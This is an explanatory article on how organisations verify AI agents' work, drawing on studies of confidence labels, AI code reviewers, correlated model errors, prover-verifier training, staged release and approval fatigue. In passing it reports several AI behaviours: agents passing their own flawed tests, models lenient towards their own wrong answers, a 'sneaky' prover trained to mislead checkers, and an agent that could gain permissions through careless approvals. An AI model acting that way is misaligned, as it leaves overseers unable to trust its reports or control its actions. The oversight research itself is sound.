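To create such scores, Zhang and colleagues have a model answer the same question many times and measure how often the other answers fail to support a claim. They then train a small add-on to predict the result from the model's internal calculations, so the model has to answer only once. This works for claims that vary between answers, but a wrong year that appeared in every answer would look certain. The heat-pump agent could make this kind of mistake if every run relied on the same outdated page from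 a trade association.

Even if a confidence score is accurate, some of the claims it rates highly will be wrong. If 120 claims each have a 95% chance of being right, about 6 of them will be wrong, and a reviewer can't tell from the score which ones.

### How people respond to uncertainty labels

In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase according to its factuality score. The researchers wrote the scores by hand and assumed they were reliable, so the study doesn't show what happens when the colours are wrong.

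In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested misleading labels with 5,151 American adults. Each person rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Most screenshots showed a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned whether or not the answer was right.

People rated how accurate answers seemed on a five-point scale, giving those marked high-confidence an average of 3.77 and those marked low-confidence 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The label thus affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect was different for wrong answers. These effects are small, and people only rated a screenshot, so the experiment can't show whether a low-confidence label would have led them to check.

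People also interpret confidence differently. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

More detailed uncertainty marks don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

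People who saw the shading agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no uncertainty information, perhaps because an answer with only a few red words looks mostly safe. People who saw the diagram searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without it. They also opened fewer links, though the paper's figures for links are inconsistent. None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66% in every group. The displays used different methods to calculate uncertainty, so the study can't isolate the effect of detail.

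Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had better results with a ranked list in *U-Lens*. They asked 18 people to check AI-written biographies, accounts of historical events and scientific explanations before passing them to a teammate. Each person could make only five checks per text. They reviewed one text with a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence, and the other with U-Lens, which lists specific doubtful points in order of priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it.

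With the labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text without errors. With U-Lens, the average was 0.13, and the whole task took 22 minutes instead of 29. The labels and many of the points in U-Lens relied on the same estimate of reliability, so how an interface presents uncertainty matters as well as the quality of the estimate.

However, people using U-Lens correctly judged only 73% of the points they checked, even though nearly all of those points contained real errors. People using the labels correctly judged 63%, and the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded texts with almost no errors, so wasted checks were less likely than they would be with a very reliable agent.

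### Lenses and projections

A reviewer who wants to know what a long contract requires of her company doesn't need to read it in order. The software developer Tony Alicea uses "lens" for what a particular evaluator needs to judge, and "projection" for the view built for it. His example of a projection is an obligation map, which gathers the obligations scattered through a 40-page contract. The entries in the map shown here are invented.

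| Who | Must do what | By when | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Deliver 40 heat pumps | 1 March | 4.2 |
| Buyer | Pay each invoice | 30 days after receiving it | 7.1 |
| Buyer | Report any defect | 5 days after delivery | 11.3 |
| Supplier | Repair reported defects | No deadline | 18.6 |

The map makes it easy to see that the buyer has five days to report a defect while the supplier has no deadline for repairing it, even though the two clauses may be ten pages apart in the contract. At 500 words a page, the contract would take 84 minutes to read at average speed. A map of 60 obligations, at 25 words each, would take about 6 minutes.

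Other reviewers need different views. Someone in finance may want every payment in date order, while a lawyer judging liability needs the limits, the exceptions and the definitions they depend on. The obligation map doesn't show whether a definition on page 2 changes the meaning of "delivery", so each row in the map should link to its clause.

A language model could build the map by reading the contract and listing the obligations. It would recognise many ways of wording them, but it might leave one out or drop an important condition, and it might make different mistakes on the next run. The reviewer would have to read the contract to be sure the map was complete, so the map would save her no time.

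When the stakes are high, it is safer to build the map with fixed rules, such as copying every sentence that contains "shall", "must" or "agrees to". These rules would miss "Payment is due within 30 days", but they would miss that wording every time, so a lawyer can discover the gap by testing the rules on old contracts and add "is due" to the list. If the contract contains 74 matching sentences and the map shows 73, software can detect that one is missing. A language model could still suggest further obligations in a separate list, as long as it can't remove any that the rules found.

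The same approach would help with the heat-pump report. A program could collect all the growth rates and group them by market and year, so that the 6% in the summary and the 9% in the fourth chapter would appear side by side.

### An answer shown with its working

Sometimes the reviewer needs information that the output leaves out. Husain gives the example of an agent that answers questions about a company's data. When asked for a product's net revenue last quarter, the agent replies "$4.21M", which the user can check only by redoing the work. Husain started his redesign of the answer from how he checks figures as a data scientist.

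The new version is the notebook mentioned earlier, with the agent's assumptions and queries. It defines net revenue as gross sales minus returns and discounts, splits the total by region and lists two unverified items. The agent estimated returns at $0.7 million because the returns table had no entries for that quarter. Also, 183 of the 12,480 customers appeared in the billing system but not in the customer database, which left $61,540 of revenue without a confirmed customer.

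A user can now see which problem to deal with first. The returns estimate equals about 17% of the answer, and the unmatched revenue about 1.5%. If returns were twice the estimate, net revenue would be $3.51 million. These figures come from a design sketch, and Husain doesn't measure how much time the design saves or how many errors it helps people catch.

For long documents, Husain would have people review the evidence before the tool writes anything. A founder asked him about a tool that turns a patient's records into a medical report, often of fifty pages or more. The doctor responsible for the report could need as long to check it as to write it. In Husain's version, the doctor first reviews 24 findings, each with a link to the records. In one, two examinations recorded opposite results for the same leg test. Once the doctor has settled such points, the tool assembles the report from them.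 The doctor still depends on the tool to pick out the right findings from the records.

### Errors outside the view

All these views save time by directing attention away from part of the work, so reviewers are more likely to miss an error there. Six of the 18 participants in Mei and colleagues' study worried that the suggested points broke up their reading or narrowed their attention. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully.

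The programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment may have had the same problem. In one program, the only likely-edit highlight was on an extra zero. Deleting the zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people who saw this highlight submitted the program with that fault, as did two of the eleven who saw none. Those with the highlight submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared with 7.5. These numbers are far too small to show that the highlight made people careless.

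A company can test a ranking by checking some of the claims it rates as safe. In the director's case, the top 30 contain 9 of the 12 wrong claims, which leaves 3 among the other 120. If she checks 20 of those 120 at random, which takes 40 minutes, she has a 42% chance of finding at least one error. If the ranking were no better than random, about ten errors would be among the 120, and her chance would be 85%. She can't tell from one report whether the ranking works, because she could easily find an error either way. If she repeated the check on ten similar reports, she would expect to find about 5 errors with the good ranking and 16 with the random one.

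These checks measure how well the ranking works but are unlikely to catch any given error, so the reviewer should always check the few figures that the recommendation depends on, wherever they rank. The interface should also label the remaining claims "not checked", because an unmarked claim can look approved.

None of this would reveal the missing subsidy, because the report makes no claim about it to rank or sample. A projection could reveal it by starting from a fixed list of topics that every market report should cover, such as competitors, regulation and subsidies. A program could then show which passages deal with each topic, and the row for subsidies would be empty. Somebody has to put subsidies on the list first, but a company can add a topic whenever a reviewer finds that a report omitted it.

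## Tests, proofs and AI reviewers

The techniques described so far make checking easier, but a person still has to do it. If machines could also check the work, human reading speed might no longer limit how much an organisation gets done. How well this works depends on the kind of check, because some guarantee much more than others.

| Kind of check | What a pass guarantees | What a person must still check |
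|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated property holds in every case | Whether the stated property is the one people need |
| Automated tests | The program gave the expected results in the cases tried | Whether those cases cover what matters, and whether the expected results are right |
| Rule-based check | The work follows the rule | Whether the rule is right, and everything the rule doesn't cover |
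| AI reviewer | Nothing, although its past results suggest how often it is right | The errors it reports, and at least a sample of what it accepts |

### Proofs, tests and rules

As with Lean proofs in mathematics, a person who relies on a formal proof about a program still has to read the statement it proves. Suppose a company proves that its payment program never pays two invoices with the same number. If two suppliers each send an invoice numbered 1001, the program will refuse to pay one of them, as the proved statement requires. Formal proof also can't cover most of a market report, because most of it can't be stated precisely enough to prove.

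Automated tests take less work than proofs, and a computer can run thousands of them after every change. If someone who understands the job writes them, they can replace much of a reviewer's reading. They are much weaker when the agent writes both the program and the tests. If the agent wrongly treats a price list as including tax, it will write a program that adds no tax and a test that passes when none is added.

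Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten current coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, taken from the histories of real projects. Each agent built on the code it had left after the previous request. The researchers checked the results with hidden tests from the projects' developers and never told the agents the outcome. The agents submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

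The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the full series. Much of that gap comes from small failure rates compounding, since an agent with a 5% chance of failing at each step would get through 20 steps without a failure only 36% of the time. Another comparison shows the harm from unnoticed mistakes more clearly, as requests failed about twice as often when the code they built on was already broken. Some of those requests were harder anyway, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' own code.

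When told only that verification had failed, agents repaired 28% to 60% of the newly failing tests, depending on the model, compared with 8% to 30% without the message. The share of completed series rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models that received repeated rejections, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as rejecting the work three times without explanation. But someone has to know that the work failed before they can send such a message, and in this experiment the failures were detected by tests the agents had not written.

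Fixed rules can check documents as well as code. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a rule for scientific reports in which the model names the file and passage behind each number, and a program confirms that the passage contains the number. In a trial with known faults, such checks caught all 49 cases in which a report, its results file and its log disagreed. They caught none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason, so the two kinds of check work better together than either alone.

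Suppose 90 of the 150 claims in the heat-pump report are figures from tables, and the agent recorded the cell each one came from. A program could check all 90 against their cells in seconds, and the director's checking time would fall from 300 minutes to 120. She would still have to judge whether the tables are reliable, because the program would also pass an inflated sales figure that the agent had copied correctly from a trade association.

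### How many errors AI reviewers catch

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early AI reviewer that pointed out errors in ChatGPT's code. OpenAI trained it on bugs that people had inserted into programs and described in comments. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that OpenAI designed CriticGPT for simpler tasks and that it wasn't suitable for everyday use. Their newer reviewer, part of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, can open the whole project and run the code. With that access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

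The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's own pull requests now receive substantial comments, up from 16%, and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. InfoQ (2026) reports that some developers doubted this was practical for teams with many pull requests.

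Both companies measured their own products, and neither reports what share of errors its reviewer misses in new code. Anthropic's 1% may also understate the false-alarm rate, because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it incorrect. Anthropic leaves the decision to approve a change to a person, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Independent tests have found that AI reviewers miss many errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewing systems on 174 pull requests, each known to contain a defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would not see how much it missed. Most of the models in that test are no longer current. *Code Review Agent Benchmark*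 (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and other tools on problems that human reviewers had raised, and they found about 40%.

Newer models don't clearly solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, judge matched pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same request. The models could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time. Seven models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong solutions. The three GPT models were strict, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models differed more in how readily they accepted solutions than in how well they could tell right from wrong.

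These wrong solutions were unusually hard to catch because each had already passed the checks of the agent that wrote it. AI reviewers would presumably catch a larger share of all the mistakes agents make, but a company needs a second reviewer for the mistakes that the agent's own checks miss.

AI reviewers miss some errors because the instructions don't specify the correct result. Dong tested AI reviewers on 110 short programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. Models from three families all missed the same 57. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of those, the written instructions didn't settle which result was correct. The raters may be wrong, and one of them had also run the experiments. But even a better reviewer can't reliably detect a violation of an unwritten requirement, so a person still has to check the instructions.

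### What false alarms cost

A reviewer that reports more errors usually raises more false alarms too, and someone has to look into each one. Trębacz and colleagues value a reported error as

(chance it is real × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is false × cost of a false alarm)

They preferred to miss some bugs rather than raise many false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

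*OpenCodeReview* (2026), a test of a tool by its own developers, shows how much results can differ between settings and models. The tool found 12% to 20% of the known problems, and 25% to 38% of its comments pointed to one. Some versions of Claude Code found 23% to 29% of the problems, but only 7% to 8% of their comments pointed to one. The table uses values within these ranges and assumes that the work has 100 real errors, each comment takes 2 minutes to check, and each false alarm wastes another 3.

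| | Cautious reviewer | Noisy reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors reported | 16 | 26 |
| False alarms | 37 | 321 |
| Human time spent on comments | 3.6 hours | 27.6 hours |

The noisy reviewer finds ten more errors but requires 24 more hours, or about 2.4 hours per extra error. That could be worthwhile for a security hole but not for a misspelt label.

False alarms are an even bigger problem when most of the work is sound. After reading each program eight times, Dong's reviewer flagged 30% of the faulty ones and 16% of the correct ones. At those rates, an AI reviewer would flag about 26 claims in the heat-pump report, including only 3 or 4 of the 12 wrong ones. If the director checked 26 claims at random, she would expect to find 2 wrong ones. The flags would help her a little in choosing what to check first, but she couldn't treat the other 124 claims as approved. These rates come from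 reviewing code, so a reviewer of market reports could do better or worse.

False alarms do less harm when an agent handles them than when a person does. Cuadron and Gupta sometimes told agents that correct work had failed, and about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds left the work correct. A company could therefore use a reviewer that raises more false alarms while the agent is still revising, and a more cautious one for comments that people will read.

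### When reviewers miss the same errors

A company can add a second AI reviewer to catch errors the first one misses, but how much this helps depends on how often both miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors escape both, which is an average of about 0.5 of the 12 wrong claims in the heat-pump report. If the second reviewer misses half of the errors the first one missed, 10% escape, or 1.2 claims on average. If it misses all of them, 20% escape, or 2.4 claims on average, the same as with one reviewer.

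AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models, even those from different companies, agreed on wrong answers more often. When one model judged another's answers, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked any mistake it shared as correct.

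Newer studies have found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

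In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Claude found 56 of them when it reviewed the work in a fresh session. A second Claude review raised the total to 64, while a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85. If Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses had been independent, the expected total would have been about 96.

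GPT-5.4 may have added more because it was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, and the difference could be due to chance. Song also couldn't check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output. Even the best pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, or 43%.

Some models are especially lenient towards their own work. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong solutions but 37% to 52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 showed a smaller difference, and several models showed none. Hiding the author's name may not solve the problem. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges that didn't know who had written each medical answer still ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did.

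Having a different model review the work can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 problems, then reviewed and corrected the drafts without running them. The table gives the share of programs that passed all the tests.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
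| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's faulty programs but broke 13 that had worked. Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, yet the result was no better than Claude's unreviewed work and cost about twice as much. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts by reviewing them, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. On this evidence, the reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the draft. A company could avoid some of the new errors by having the reviewer report problems instead of rewriting the work, or by running the tests again after each correction.

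### Training models to write checkable work

Another way to make checking cheaper is to train the model that produces the work to make it easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that a model trained only to get school mathematics problems right wrote solutions that people had trouble judging in limited time. They then trained two models against each other:

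1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
2. A larger model, the prover, receives instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again on solutions from all the rounds so far, and the cycle repeats.

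The helpful prover can't succeed just by sounding convincing, because the sneaky role forces the verifier to learn to reject convincing mistakes. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong solution from either role.

As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the checker in training was only a small model. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. The training requires problems with known answers, and a forecast of the Polish market doesn't have one.

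The clearer solutions were also less often correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the clearer model's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Out of 100 answers, the clearer model would give 40 wrong ones instead of 20. Even if readers caught none of the other model's 20 mistakes, they would have to catch more than 20 of the clearer model's 40 to let fewer errors through.

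Kim and Lee try to make solutions easier to check without losing accuracy. They train one model to find the answer, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests, accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after it. They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so the experiment shows only that the rewriting can preserve accuracy.

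### Releasing first and undoing later

A company can also review less beforehand and rely on finding and undoing mistakes afterwards. Software companies often do this through staged release, in which they give a new version to a few users, monitor what happens, and either extend the release or restore the old version.

Suppose an online shop sends 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly orders through a new, AI-written checkout program. If a fault ruins one order in 50, about 20 orders fail, and the shop can switch back before the other 99,000 are at risk. If the fault ruins only one order in 1,000, the trial has a 37% chance of producing no failures. Monitoring therefore works best for faults that are frequent and easy to notice.

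The company must also be able to undo the harm. The table shows how these conditions apply to five kinds of work. Its entries are illustrative judgements.

| Work | When a mistake would show | What the company can undo | Release before full review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New layout for a web page | Within hours, in visitors' behaviour | Nearly everything | Yes, to a few visitors first |
| Sorting invoices by type | Within weeks, if someone checks samples | Nearly everything, if it keeps the originals | Yes |
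| Payment to a new supplier | Perhaps only when the accounts don't balance | Only what the supplier returns | No |
| E-mail that reveals the Warsaw plan | Perhaps never | Nothing | No |
| Report behind a five-year lease | Possibly after years | Little | No |

Later review also becomes harder if other work depends on the mistake. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, but 69% when three or more were. Across the ten models, agents that received no feedback eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of the failing tests. Once an agent fixed a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. A company that releases first should therefore check each piece of work before building on it, even if it skips a full review.

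An agent can safely try more actions in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where its work can't affect anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Codex that lets actions inside the sandbox run freely and has a separate agent review those that would reach outside it.

The director's board can't test a five-year lease this way, but it can make a decision that is easier to reverse. It could rent a small office in Warsaw for six months and see whether any factories place orders. If the report was wrong about the market, the company would lose only six months' rent and wages.

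## Approval without checking, and pauses added on purpose

The director can't unsend an e-mail that reveals her company's plans, so the agent should ask her before it sends one. Her approval protects the company only if she reads the message first. If the agent has already asked her fifty times that morning whether it may open a web page, she may click "Approve" out of habit.

### Why a review turns into a click

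People tend to accept what an automated system suggests, even when they would have decided better alone. Researchers call this automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) measured it by asking participants to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals. Without help, they were right 49% of the time. When a simulated AI gave a wrong suggestion for the same meals, with an explanation, they were right only 8% of the time.

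Buçinca and colleagues think people form a general impression of how competent the AI is and rely on that, rarely judging each suggestion by itself. This is a reasonable way to save effort if the AI is usually right. In this experiment the AI was right three times in four, and across all the meals its help raised the share of correctly chosen ingredients from 42% to 56%.

The habit of approving without checking grows stronger when errors are rare. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 100 is wrong. Someone who checked every request carefully would find a reason to refuse about once every two days, and all her other checks would change nothing. Bainbridge's factory operators had a similar problem watching displays that rarely changed.

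Fluent output makes checking even easier to skip. Nielsen describes a "Plausibility Trap", in which an instant, authoritative answer on a clean screen tempts people not to examine it.

Confidence is also linked to how carefully people check. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft Research survey of knowledge workers, in which people with more confidence in AI put less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept scrutinising the output. This is only a correlation, and some people may trust AI more because they give it easy tasks that need little scrutiny. If confidence does affect checking, the director is likely to scrutinise the report less, because she doesn't know the Polish market, which is why she asked for the report.

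### The strain of supervising AI

People may also check less because they are tired. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 American workers for Boston Consulting Group and defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI too much. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the AI users in the survey said they had experienced brain fry, and that people who used several tools or supervised several agents were most at risk.

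Workers whose use of AI required close oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some said they made more small mistakes. Of those with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of those without it.

The survey can't show that supervising AI caused the fatigue, because demanding jobs may involve both more supervision and more strain. The workers also reported their own mistakes, and nobody counted the errors they approved when tired. Most AI users in the survey didn't report brain fry, and it was less common where managers provided training and support.

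### What users of coding agents approve

Coding agents provide much better evidence, because their software records each approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve its actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of plans.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people were careless. To test whether people were reading the commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request displayed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when that request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

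People might be more careful than the testers, who had none of their own files at risk. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start, and if so, the drop from 17% to 5% overstates how much attention fades. But even the early testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers refused only 6 that the automated check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

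Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it then made the default for individual and team plans. It still recommends manual review of actions when a change to important live systems could do a lot of damage.

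### Nielsen's case for friction

Designers usually try to remove friction, meaning anything that slows the user down. Nielsen thinks they should still do this for routine jobs such as sorting spam, but that software should deliberately slow people down before financial transactions, medical decisions and sensitive e-mails. Calibrated friction means pauses and confirmations whose strength depends on how risky and reversible an action is.

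If an agent proposes to move $500, for example, Nielsen would have the user authorise items separately instead of offering an "Approve All" button. He would also add a delay, such as a three-second countdown, and highlight where the information came from. He wants agents to earn wider permissions gradually, which he calls progressive delegation. Buçinca and colleagues tested another technique, asking for the user's own judgement before showing the AI's. The table applies these ideas to the heat-pump agent.

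| Technique | What the director experiences | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate confirmation | Each outgoing message has its own "Approve" button | She clicks through them all |
| Short delay | The button doesn't work for the first three seconds | She waits without reading |
| Judgement first | She writes down her own view before seeing the recommendation | She doesn't know enough to have one |
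| Progressive delegation | The agent only drafts messages at first, and later sends routine ones itself | It gains permissions through approvals she gave without thinking |

Nielsen argues that the right amount of friction depends on the user's role, the organisation's risk tolerance and whether the action can be undone. Companies already do this when they require a more senior signature for a larger expense. He presents this as a design argument and reports no test of the three-second delay.

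### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule is to pause if

chance the action is wrong × chance the pause catches it × loss > cost of the pause

The loss is what the mistake would still cost after people had undone as much of it as they could. The next table assumes that a user's time is worth $60 an hour and that each pause takes 20 seconds, including the time she needs to leave her other work and return to it, so each pause costs $0.33. The other numbers are also assumptions, except the 5% in the last row, which comes from Anthropic's testers.

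| Action | Chance it is wrong | Chance the pause catches it | Loss | Average saving | Worth $0.33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send $500 to a new recipient | 1% | 50% | $500 | $2.50 | Yes |
| The same transfer, if the bank can reverse it | 1% | 50% | $20 | $0.10 | No |
| Archive an e-mail | 2% | 50% | $1 | $0.01 | No |
| Send $500 after 50 other requests | 1% | 5% | $500 | $0.25 | No |

A user needs about a minute to find a wrongly archived e-mail, which costs $1 of their time. Even a three-second prompt would cost $0.05 and save only $0.01 on average.

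Pausing before the transfer is worthwhile if the user would catch at least 6.7% of the mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught well over that share early in a session but less than that after 50 requests. They were reviewing commands, so the exact figures may not apply to payments.

Unnecessary prompts therefore waste time and also make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose an agent makes one transfer and archives 60 e-mails each day. If it asks only about the transfer, the user gains $2.17 a day on average. If it asks about everything and she catches just 5% of the mistakes, she spends about $20 worth of time on prompts and saves only $0.31. She also loses most of the protection that the transfer prompt gave her, which a designer would miss by judging each prompt separately.

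Nielsen says a $500 transfer needs high friction in a personal banking app but is a "rounding error" for a company's finance system. The rule only partly supports this. A $500 error costs the company $500 too, so if 1% of its transfers were wrong, a pause would still be worthwhile. A company usually needs less friction because its errors are rarer and easier to reverse. If software has matched the payment to an order, perhaps one in 2,000 is wrong, and a known supplier might return all but $50. The pause would then save about a cent per transfer. For a household, losing $500 could mean missing the rent, which makes the true loss larger than the transfer.

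### Experiments that made people think first

The idea of forcing people to think comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested three:

- people decided first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
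- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, behind a message that the AI was processing the image
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The analysis covered 199 people after careless responses were excluded. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 64% of the time. With the forcing functions, this fell to 48%, and the share who chose the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people did better still without the AI. On the whole decision, which also included choosing a replacement, agreement with the AI's wrong answer fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other.

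Across all meals, including those where the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient 56% of the time without forcing and 57% with it. These averages imply that forcing made people slightly worse when the AI was right, with roughly 67% correct instead of 72%. That trade makes sense for a payment that nobody can recover, where accepting a wrong suggestion does much more harm than questioning a right one, but less sense for sorting e-mail.

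People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who gave higher ratings for trust and liking tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

The benefit also varied between people. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient to remove.

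These results offer little support for Nielsen's three-second countdown. The delay in the experiment was ten times as long, and it came before people saw the suggestion, so they could form their own answer while they waited. A countdown on an "Approve" button starts after the user has seen what the agent proposes.

Evidence from language models is more mixed. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions in an experiment on AI-written plans. People who had to name an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but significantly fewer only than the group that answered a what-if question. None of the forcing questions significantly reduced overreliance compared with no question.

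In a second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, naming an assumption was instead associated with less accurate feedback. That analysis also reversed which tasks people found easier, so the conflict may come from an error in how the researchers coded the answers. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for any particular question.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest that the questions at least changed where people looked. Some who had skipped the plan had to read it, and participants often went back to the source material. This extra reading could help a reviewer notice an error, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch more of them.

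*Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which cognitive forcing may have made automation bias worse, along with "alert fatigue" among physicians.

### Letting the agent earn wider permissions

With progressive delegation, an agent first writes drafts, then prepares actions for approval, then carries out low-risk actions by itself. It may take actions with high stakes or effects outside the company only after that. Nielsen would let the user widen the agent's permissions as its record improves.

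*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from the user's past decisions. In one test, a simulated user had approved 95% of requests, so the agent stopped asking for approval before carrying out low-risk plans. It still had to ask about security-sensitive files, no matter how often the user had approved its work.

Past approvals are poor evidence that an agent is reliable, though. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, and an agent that counted those approvals as evidence of its reliability would give itself more freedom. It would be safer to count only actions that somebody checked properly, or whose results later proved correct.

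The number of checks needed before removing a pause depends on how much a mistake would cost. With the assumptions used so far, a pause before a $500 transfer is worthwhile unless fewer than about one transfer in 750 is wrong. To be 95% confident of that, a company would need about 2,250 checked transfers without an error. For a mistake that costs $20, such as booking the wrong meeting room, the limit is one in 30, and about 90 checked bookings without an error would be enough. Progressive delegation therefore suits frequent actions whose mistakes cost little. Few individuals will make enough large transfers to justify removing the pause based on the agent's record, and a company that switches to a new model may have to start counting again.

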